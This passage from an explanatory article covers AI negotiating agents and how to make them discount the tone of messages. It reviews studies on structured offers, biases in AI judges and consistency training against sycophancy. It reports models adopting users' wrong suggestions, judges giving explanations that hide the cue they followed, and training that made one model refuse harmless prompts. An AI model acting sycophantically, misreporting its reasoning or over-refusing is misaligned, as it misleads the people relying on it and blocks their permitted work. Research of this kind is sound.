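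In a typical task, one agent knows about an order for a crafting table, and the other knows which of them is supposed to build it. Each proposal lists the steps the sender will take and the steps it wants its partner to take. Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of communicating proposals: a compact formal language called Short DSL, JSON with the same fields, and free-form dialogue. They trained a small model with 0.8 billion parameters to use each one.

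| Format | Tasks completed | Average tokens generated | Median time to reach a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short DSL | 128 of 128 | 78.6 | 2.27 seconds |
| JSON | 128 of 128 | 267.6 | 7.07 seconds |
| Free-form dialogue | 128 of 128 | 265.8 | 7.13 seconds |

JSON was almost as slow as conversation because the model had to generate about as many tokens, the word fragments it produces one at a time. A structured offer like C-1 may therefore save little time if a model writes out every field name. The clinic's agent could instead generate only the values, such as the price and date, and ordinary software could build the JSON around them.

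Zhu and colleagues also prompted a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to use Short DSL or dialogue. It completed all 768 trials with Short DSL and 766 with dialogue, but it took longer to produce a commitment with dialogue, averaging 6.17 seconds compared with 4.29 for Short DSL.

### Keeping the wrong promise

In *GenCoord*, one agent commits to handing over materials, and its partner commits to doing the remaining work once software has verified the handover. Zhu and colleagues check separately whether the agents kept these commitments and whether they completed the original task:

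commitment fulfilled = handover verified AND agreed outcome reached

task successful = steps executed properly AND original outcome reached AND work done by the right agent.

Agents can fulfill their commitments without completing their task. In one test, DeepSeek received false feedback about which agent had to do the crafting. Over 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, but never completed the task as assigned. With correct feedback, they succeeded in 419 of 480 trials.

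Agents made the same kind of mistake without false feedback. In one set of runs, a model chose the assignment from a written description. In 2,181 of the 2,198 failures after a commitment, the agents correctly carried out the wrong assignment. A clearer format for messages between agents can't prevent these failures, because the model has misunderstood the task before it sends anything.

The clinic's agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it misunderstands the purchasing manager and agrees to delivery in five weeks at $180. The offer passes validation, the monitors arrive on day 35 and the clinic pays. Both companies have kept their commitments, but the clinic has gone without monitors for three weeks longer than the manager intended. Removing the message text might make such a mistake harder to catch. If the manufacturer had been able to write, "Glad to hear there's no rush," someone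 at the clinic might have noticed the mistake.

### Habits that remain in the numbers

An agent that sees only offers can still learn information that reflects the other side's model more than its principal. In the supply contract, for example, the sellers had the same production costs and instructions. But GPT-5.2 selling to GPT-5-mini held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini selling to GPT-5.2, and left its buyer 35.2 percent of the gain instead of 52.3 percent.

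An agent's pace can also come from a setting in its prompt. Liang and Xu varied how patient the prompt told agents to be and found that a buyer can sometimes profit by making its agent less patient than the buyer is. For a patient buyer using GPT-5-mini, this raised average profit by $234. Such an agent would seem hurried even though its principal was not.

Shah and colleagues came closer to testing whether offers reflect a principal's circumstances. They varied how badly each side needed a deal but kept the buyer's target and maximum price the same. One buyer was an investor with several other houses to choose from. Another had young children, a wife who wanted to move as soon as possible, and no other house lined up.

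When the agents could exchange only numbers, each model's buyers still tended to centre their offers on a similar price across the scenarios. That price was around $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, with some modest increases, about $226,500 for GPT-4o-mini, and between $231,000 and $234,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. A seller that took offers around $233,000 as a sign of desperation would therefore mostly have been identifying buyers that used GPT-4.1-nano.

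The same problem could affect the Bayesian estimator that infers priorities from offers, because its estimates depend on an assumption about how ambitious the other side is. An agent's ambition depends partly on the model it runs on, so the manufacturer could misjudge the clinic's priorities even if it reads only the clinic's offers.

That last step is an inference, because these studies measured how agents bargain, not what their counterparts concluded about the principals. A direct test would keep a principal's preferences fixed, change the model that makes its offers, and ask an agent that reads the offers to estimate the principal's priorities and reservation value. Liang and Xu already instructed their sellers to record a private belief about the buyer's demand, so a similar experiment could also compare the accuracy of those beliefs with and without messages.

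Even so, offers deserve more weight than tone. A clinic that offers $200 may have to pay it, while polite wording commits it to nothing. The buyers' opening quantities in the supply contract also did reflect their real demand. The agent reading the offers has to separate the principal's interests from the model's habits. Typed offers make this easier because software can calculate a model's usual opening demand and speed of concession from the record, as Bergemann and colleagues did in their market. If the manufacturer knows which model the clinic uses, it can look for departures from that model's usual behaviour; otherwise, it should be less confident about what the offers mean.

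### When removing the text is worth the cost

For the flagship models in the supply contract, removing messages lowered efficiency by 0.6 points without losing any deals. In TERMS-Bench, agents that read an informative tone captured between 0.9 and 6.3 points less of the available gain. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures both sides' combined result and the second measures one side's. But they suggest that a company with a strong model could reasonably give up message text when its offer format covers everything the two sides need to settle.

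The case for removing the text is weaker for older or smaller models, since agreement among the baseline group fell by 6.2 points. In the earlier negotiation competition, agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, so a company that removes the text may lose some of that benefit.

Removing conversation probably does more harm in real contract negotiations than the experiments suggest. The supply contract had only two terms, quantity and payment, and each had a field. But there is no field for the clinic's loading bay closing at noon, or for panels the manufacturer may have stuck at customs. The companies could bargain in numbers and allow text only when talks stall or just before acceptance, when an explanation is most likely to save a deal or expose a mistake. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, and the agents would still need a way to discount the tone of the few messages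 allowed.

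## Prompting and training agents to discount tone

A company that keeps the message text can try to make its own agent less sensitive to tone. Prompting is easier, since it works with any model that takes instructions. Training changes the model itself, so the company needs a model it can fine-tune (train further on its own examples). If the clinic writes that it needs the monitors by the 3rd, the manufacturer's agent should account for the date and give almost no weight to the thanks around it.

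### Three instructions for a reading agent

The manufacturer could add these instructions to its agent's prompt:

1. "Judge the other side's priorities from its offers and its statements. Polite, curt or impatient wording usually comes from its software, so do not treat it as evidence."
2. "For each priority you report, cite the offers or quote the statement that supports it. If nothing does, answer 'unknown'."
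3. "Record an estimate from the offers before you read any messages. Change it afterwards only if a message contains a new statement."

An agent that took the first instruction too far might dismiss "we need two weeks" as posturing and overlook the claim in it. Examples in the prompt can help, such as one showing that "we need two weeks" and "we'd be so grateful, but we do need two weeks" should be interpreted the same way.

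The demand for citations lets software check part of the agent's work. After the clinic's four offers, in which the price rose while delivery stayed at two weeks, the agent might return this:

```json
{
  "issue": "delivery_weeks",
  "priority": "high",
  "evidence": [
    {"offers": [1, 2, 3, 4]},
    {"quote": "Delivery matters more to us than the length of the warranty."}
  ]
}
```

Ordinary software can confirm that the offers exist and that the quotation appears in a message. It can't tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion, or whether the agent reached the conclusion because of that evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) note in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that models often follow a hint without mentioning it when they explain their answer. The manufacturer's agent could likewise form its view from a curt message and then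 find an offer to cite as evidence.

The parser in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* has to report a signal even when an agent has expressed no preference. The option to answer "unknown" avoids this weakness.

The reading order requires two calls to the model. In the first, the agent sees only the typed offers and records an estimate, such as a 73 percent chance that delivery is the clinic's top priority. In the second, it also sees the messages and can revise the estimate only if it quotes the statement that prompted the change. If it lowers the estimate to 60 percent without quoting anything, the software keeps 73. Putting both steps in a single prompt would be weaker because the model would already see the messages when it made its first estimate.

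### Warnings about tone in AI judges

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings like the first instruction on AI judges, models that compare answers and pick the correct one. To test the effect of assertive wording, they used 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. Another model rewrote each wrong answer to sound certain ("It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously") and each right answer to sound hesitant. They used a separate set of 500 science questions to test whether judges preferred options with positive or emotionally appealing language.

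The warning named the bias and told the judge not to let it affect the choice. The warning about assertive wording added that a hesitant answer could still be right. Yin and colleagues also tried self-critique, in which the judge answers, checks its answer for signs of the bias and then decides again. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly.

| Judge | Assertive wording: no warning | Warning | Self-critique | Emotional wording: no warning | Warning | Self-critique |
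|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

With assertive wording, the warning roughly halved the mistakes of the two weaker judges, from 38 to 20 for gpt-oss-120b and from 36 to 18 for Gemma. Claude made only five mistakes without the warning. With emotional wording, the warning helped Claude by 4.4 points and had no effect on gpt-oss-120b.

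Naming the particular bias helped, even though the prompt without the warning already told judges to avoid bias and be objective. Naming it mattered less for self-critique. When Claude checked its own answer for "any systematic bias", it scored 99.2 percent with assertive wording and 90.2 percent with emotional wording, about as well as when told which bias to look for.

These figures probably overstate how well the warning works, because in the test of assertive wording the confident answer was always wrong. A judge that simply preferred hesitant answers would have scored 100 percent. The test therefore can't distinguish a judge that ignores confidence from one that distrusts it. A negotiating agent that distrusted firm wording would mistake a curt clinic for a flexible one.

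Yin and colleagues also tested wrong answers that cited made-up research. Here a warning in advance worked much better than self-critique afterwards, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 initially wrong answers, compared with 28. In the typical failure, Claude recognised the citation as fake but decided that it had picked the answer for its relevance to the question. A negotiating agent could defend a tone-based reading in the same way, which is a reason to put the warning before the messages rather than rely on a review at the end.

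Other work on judges is less encouraging. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases and reports that strong judges, including the now old Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several of them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) identifies style as the largest bias in five judge models. Five of its 20 statistical tests of debiasing strategies showed a significant effect, and only two of those remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The best strategy also differed between models, so a manufacturer that changes its model should retest its instructions.

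A model judging factual answers can compare them with what it already knows. It lacks this advantage when negotiating, because no model has learned in training what this clinic wants.

### What the agent reads first

Liu's experiment in *The Civilization Framework* shows how much reading order can matter, although it used false claims and did not vary tone. Claude Opus 5 received 53 factual questions that it couldn't reliably answer from memory. In some trials, the prompt included a plausible wrong answer attributed to another agent. In others, the model recorded its own answer, called a sealed answer, before seeing the wrong one.

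When the model could search the web but not open pages or run code, it adopted the wrong answer in 54.2 percent of trials if that answer came first, and in 31.6 percent if the wrong answer came after a sealed answer.

Liu calls these results exploratory. The model exceeded its limit on tool calls in 15.5 percent of trials, which failed a check that Liu had registered in advance. The prompts in the two conditions also differed in length and structure, and those differences may explain some of the gap. The experiment used only one model, on questions that Liu chose because they were hard to look up.

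An early estimate seems to protect an agent mainly when it has good evidence behind it. The model switched to the false claim in only two of the 68 trials where its sealed answer was right, but in 64 of the 141 where it was wrong. If the clinic has made only one offer, the manufacturer's agent will have little to base an estimate on, and the message may still sway it.

Liu also tried a label marking the claim as unverified, with an instruction to treat it as a hypothesis. With the label, the model still adopted the false claim in 49.5 percent of trials, and the reduction was statistically detectable in only one of two planned analyses. Letting the model open pages and run code to check the claim made far more difference. Its adoption rate for a false claim that came first was then 4.2 percent.

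An instruction to be sceptical is most useful to a model that has other evidence to judge by. This may explain why warnings worked better for Yin and colleagues' judges, which often knew enough to reject a wrong answer. In a negotiation, typed offers provide such evidence, so an instruction to ignore manner should work better alongside structured offers than with prose alone. None of these studies tested this.

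The model in Liu's experiment accepted true claims just as readily. Its accuracy rose from 32.5 to 99.5 percent when the other agent gave the right answer first. A model that had learned to resist everything other agents told it would have lost nearly all of that gain. Training methods also risk teaching a model to reject true claims along with false ones.

### Training a model on its own clean answers

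*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond the same way to inputs that differ only in an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Each training example has two versions. The clean prompt is a multiple-choice question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" The wrapped prompt is the same question with a statement that the user likes one of the wrong answers.

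Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues developed earlier, works on the model's output:

1. The model answers the clean prompt before any training.
2. The researchers attach that answer to the wrapped prompt.
3. They fine-tune the model to give the same answer when it sees the wrapped prompt.

If the clean answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the training reduces

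loss(BCT) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to its clean answer even with the user's opinion in the prompt. Nobody has to write example answers, because the model generates its own.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state instead. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. ACT pushes the activations for the wrapped prompt towards those for the clean one:

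loss(ACT) = average over tokens t and layers l of ‖h(wrapped, t, l) − h₀(clean, t, l)‖².

Here h₀ comes from the model as it was before training and stays fixed. The two prompts differ in length, so Irpan and colleagues compare them only over the identical text at the end, which here is the question.

The researchers first tested the idea without training, by copying activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

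The next table gives the results of training for five models, all of them now old. Resistance is how often the model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested, and accuracy is its score on the same kind of question with no suggestion.

| Model | Resistance: untrained | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
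| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods raised resistance by roughly 10 to 15 points in the Gemma models, usually without reducing accuracy. The gains were much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, which already resisted most suggestions.

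Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around a model's refusals. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, while ACT cut it only to 52.2 percent. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and the share it answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 percent.

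Irpan and colleagues expect that training on suitable harmless examples would fix much of this. They also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much. A negotiating agent with that fault would ignore the clinic's deadlines as well as its thanks.

### Matching attention and MLP layers

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more places to enforce consistency. Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the one it is processing. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares these patterns for the two prompts:

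loss(AttCT) = average of JSD(attention on clean prompt, attention on wrapped prompt).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) does the same for the MLP, the part of each layer that transforms the information attention has gathered:

loss(MLPCT) = 1 − average of cos(MLP state on clean prompt, MLP state on wrapped prompt).

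The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

Both new methods beat BCT by a wide margin on a test of sycophancy, averaged over five models. BCT did better against several other problems. In one of these tests, a user repeatedly rejected the model's work for up to 20 turns, and Gemma 3 27B's replies read as increasingly distressed. BCT reduced this apparent distress to nearly zero, but ACT, AttCT and MLPCT all made it worse than in the untrained model. A negotiating agent also receives many rejections, so success on single questions is weak evidence that a method would hold up over ten rounds of haggling.

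The three internal methods also need text that both versions of a prompt share, because they compare it token by token. A courteous message and a curt one use different words, so these methods could compare only the parts around them, such as the offers and the final question. BCT doesn't need shared text, so it is easier to adapt to tone.

### Ignoring good cues along with bad ones

Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, as did Gautam and colleagues in their sycophancy tests. A model could pass these tests by ignoring every suggestion, including correct ones. To check whether this had happened, Gupta and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, AttCT and a fourth method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

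They then measured how often a wrong suggestion made the model give up a right answer (*harmful-cue following*) and how often a right suggestion corrected a wrong answer (*helpful-cue following*). They called a method selective if it reduced harmful-cue following by at least 5 percentage points and reduced helpful-cue following by no more than half as much.

None of the four methods was selective. For Gemma, helpful-cue following fell by 1.10 to 1.32 times as much as harmful-cue following, depending on the method. For Llama, the ratio was 1.24 to 1.36, except with BCT, which barely reduced harmful-cue following. The result also held when right and wrong suggestions appeared on the same questions. Training seems to have weakened the influence of suggestions without removing the mechanism behind it. When Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer,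 they corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors.

This happens because a model minimises each of these losses by ignoring the cue. Of the 1,213 training examples, 239 contained right suggestions, but BCT still trained the model to give its own clean answer. For Gemma, that answer disagreed with the right suggestion in 144 of the 239 cases, so the training taught the model to reject good advice.

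Gupta and colleagues tried to fix BCT by making its targets depend on whether the suggestion was right. One version, which used the known correct answers, reduced both helpful-cue and harmful-cue following less than ordinary BCT did, and it was still not selective.

A negotiating agent may have an easier task because "by the 3rd" and "whenever suits" are visibly different statements. "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so a model that doesn't know the answer can't easily tell which it is. The study therefore shows that an objective that rewards only sameness won't teach a model to separate tone from substance, but it doesn't show that a model would fail to separate them in a negotiation.

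The position of the cue also mattered. During training, the cue always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of harmful-cue following. That would be a problem in bargaining, where the newest message usually comes last. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work on cues at the end too, although for Llama this halved its effect on cues at the beginning.

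### When the clean answer is already wrong

Consistency training copies a model's behaviour from clean prompts to wrapped ones, including any faults. Gupta and colleagues report that Africa and Mani (2026) applied BCT, ACT and other variants to models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic, and that the training made them more sycophantic. The increase was statistically significant for ACT. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the same result in *Position*, even though they argue for training models to be consistent.

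In negotiators, this fault would appear as projection, which had the largest effect in the restyling test. If the manufacturer's agent assumes the clinic shares its priorities when the wording is neutral, BCT would train it to assume the same when the wording is courteous or curt. Its readings of the clinic's priorities would no longer depend on tone, but they would be more consistently wrong.

### A training set for negotiation

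A better training set would contain pairs that need the same reading and pairs that need different ones. Pres and colleagues give the two requirements as equations. Let f be the model's reading of a message x, and let g be a change to the message. *Invariance* means that the reading stays the same:

f(g(x)) = f(x).

*Equivariance* means that the reading changes in a matching way, which g′ describes:

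f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)).

A change of tone calls for invariance, and a change of deadline calls for equivariance. Four messages are enough to show both:

| | Fixed date | Flexible date |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | "Thank you so much! Please deliver by the 3rd." | "Thank you so much! Please deliver whenever suits." |
| Curt | "Deliver by the 3rd." | "Deliver whenever suits." |

Suppose the typed offers are identical in all four cases and the agent must estimate the probability *p* that the clinic's delivery date is fixed. The two messages in each column form a *tone pair* and should get the same *p*. The two messages in each row form a *substance pair*, and *p* should be high for the fixed date and low for the flexible one.

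Every tone has to appear equally often with every kind of statement in the training set. If most of the courteous messages were flexible, the agent could do well by treating courtesy as a sign of flexibility, which is the mistake the training should prevent.

### One score for tone and one for substance

The tone score measures how little the reading moves when only the manner changes:

tone score = 1 − average of |p(courteous) − p(curt)| over all tone pairs.

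The substance score is the share of substance pairs that the agent reads correctly in both versions:

substance score = share of pairs with p(fixed date) > 0.5 and p(flexible date) < 0.5.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table works them out for four imaginary agents.

| Agent | Courteous, fixed | Curt, fixed | Courteous, flexible | Curt, flexible | Tone score | Substance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
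| Reacts only to tone | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ignores the message | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reacts to both | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reacts only to substance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The tone score is misleading by itself because the agent that ignores the message gets a perfect score. A manufacturer would do better with the agent that reacts to both tone and content, since it at least responds to the deadline.

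Researchers should report both scores before and after training, as Gupta and colleagues did for harmful and helpful cues. If the tone score rises from 0.80 to 0.95 while the substance score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the training has mostly taught the agent to ignore what messages say as well as their tone. The substance score is calculated as if the clinic is telling the truth, so it measures only whether the agent understood the message. The clinic's offers can help to answer the separate question of whether to believe it.

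### Writing the pairs

The rewriting software from Li and colleagues' restyling test could produce tone pairs in bulk. If too many rewritten messages contain different numbers from the originals, an automatic check flags the problem before anyone uses the results.

Training data need a stricter check, since comparing numbers would miss a change from "by the 3rd" to "ideally by the 3rd". A person or a second model could list the claims in each version without knowing which tone the rewriter had aimed for. If the lists differ, the pair should be moved to the substance pairs or discarded. This test would count the remark that a car's owner is "pretty motivated" as a claim, so the training wouldn't teach an agent to ignore it.

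The simulator in TERMS-Bench could also generate tone pairs, because it fixes each offer before generating the wording, but two of its settings would have to change. Only the sentiment should vary within a tone pair, and the simulator's "pressure" posture encourages wording about urgency and deadlines, which are claims. The simulator also ties tone to the counterpart's stance by default, whereas a training set should assign tone at random.

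### Training on the pairs

Ordinary BCT could use the tone pairs, but the clean prompt should contain a plain version of the message with every claim intact. If it contains the offers but no message, the model learns to behave as though the clinic had written nothing, and its substance score falls.

The true answer is a safer target than the model's own. In generated negotiations, the researchers know whether the clinic's date is fixed, so they can train on

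loss = average error in p + λ × average of (p(courteous) − p(curt))²,

where λ sets how heavily differences in tone count. Pres and colleagues describe this general form, which adds a penalty for inconsistency to an ordinary training objective. They want both parts because consistency has trivial solutions. An agent that always answered 0.5 would have no inconsistency at all, but its average error would be large.

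Reinforcement learning or preference training may work better than fine-tuning on fixed answers. Gupta and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained models on suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. Those models still performed well when it was right. Gupta and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which preference training taught a model when to accept persuasion, while supervised training on the same targets did not.

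Besides new copies of the training messages, the test should include tones that the agent hasn't met, such as an exasperated cowboy's, and should put the message both before and after the offers. It also needs a control model trained on the same answers with neutral wording only. On Gemma, Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with no suggestions in the prompts, achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction on their test set. Without such a control, a manufacturer could credit the tone pairs with an improvement that came from the extra training.

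A company should also repeat the test after any later fine-tuning. When Gupta and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary instructions, the models again followed harmful cues more often, although so did the model without consistency training.

None of the studies described here trained negotiators on pairs like these. Li and colleagues used restyled transcripts only to measure a model they left unchanged. The consistency-training experiments involved multiple-choice questions, jailbreaks and similar tests. It is therefore unknown how far the two scores would improve together in a negotiating agent, or whether a better reading would lead to better offers.

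### Agents that use tone as a signal

Some designers want tone to carry information. *MIND* (2026) describes agents that plan a trip together and use expressive language, such as "I really want this!", to show how much an item matters. A separate module infers the others' priorities from their messages. According to the paper, expressive agents without that module end in stubborn deadlock. Agents that have the module but can't express themselves give way too easily on what they care about.

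In a group like this, the tone comes from the priority, so an agent trained to ignore tone would lose information. The clinic and the manufacturer have no such agreement about what enthusiasm means, and either could exaggerate it. They could use the weights to state how strongly they feel about an issue.
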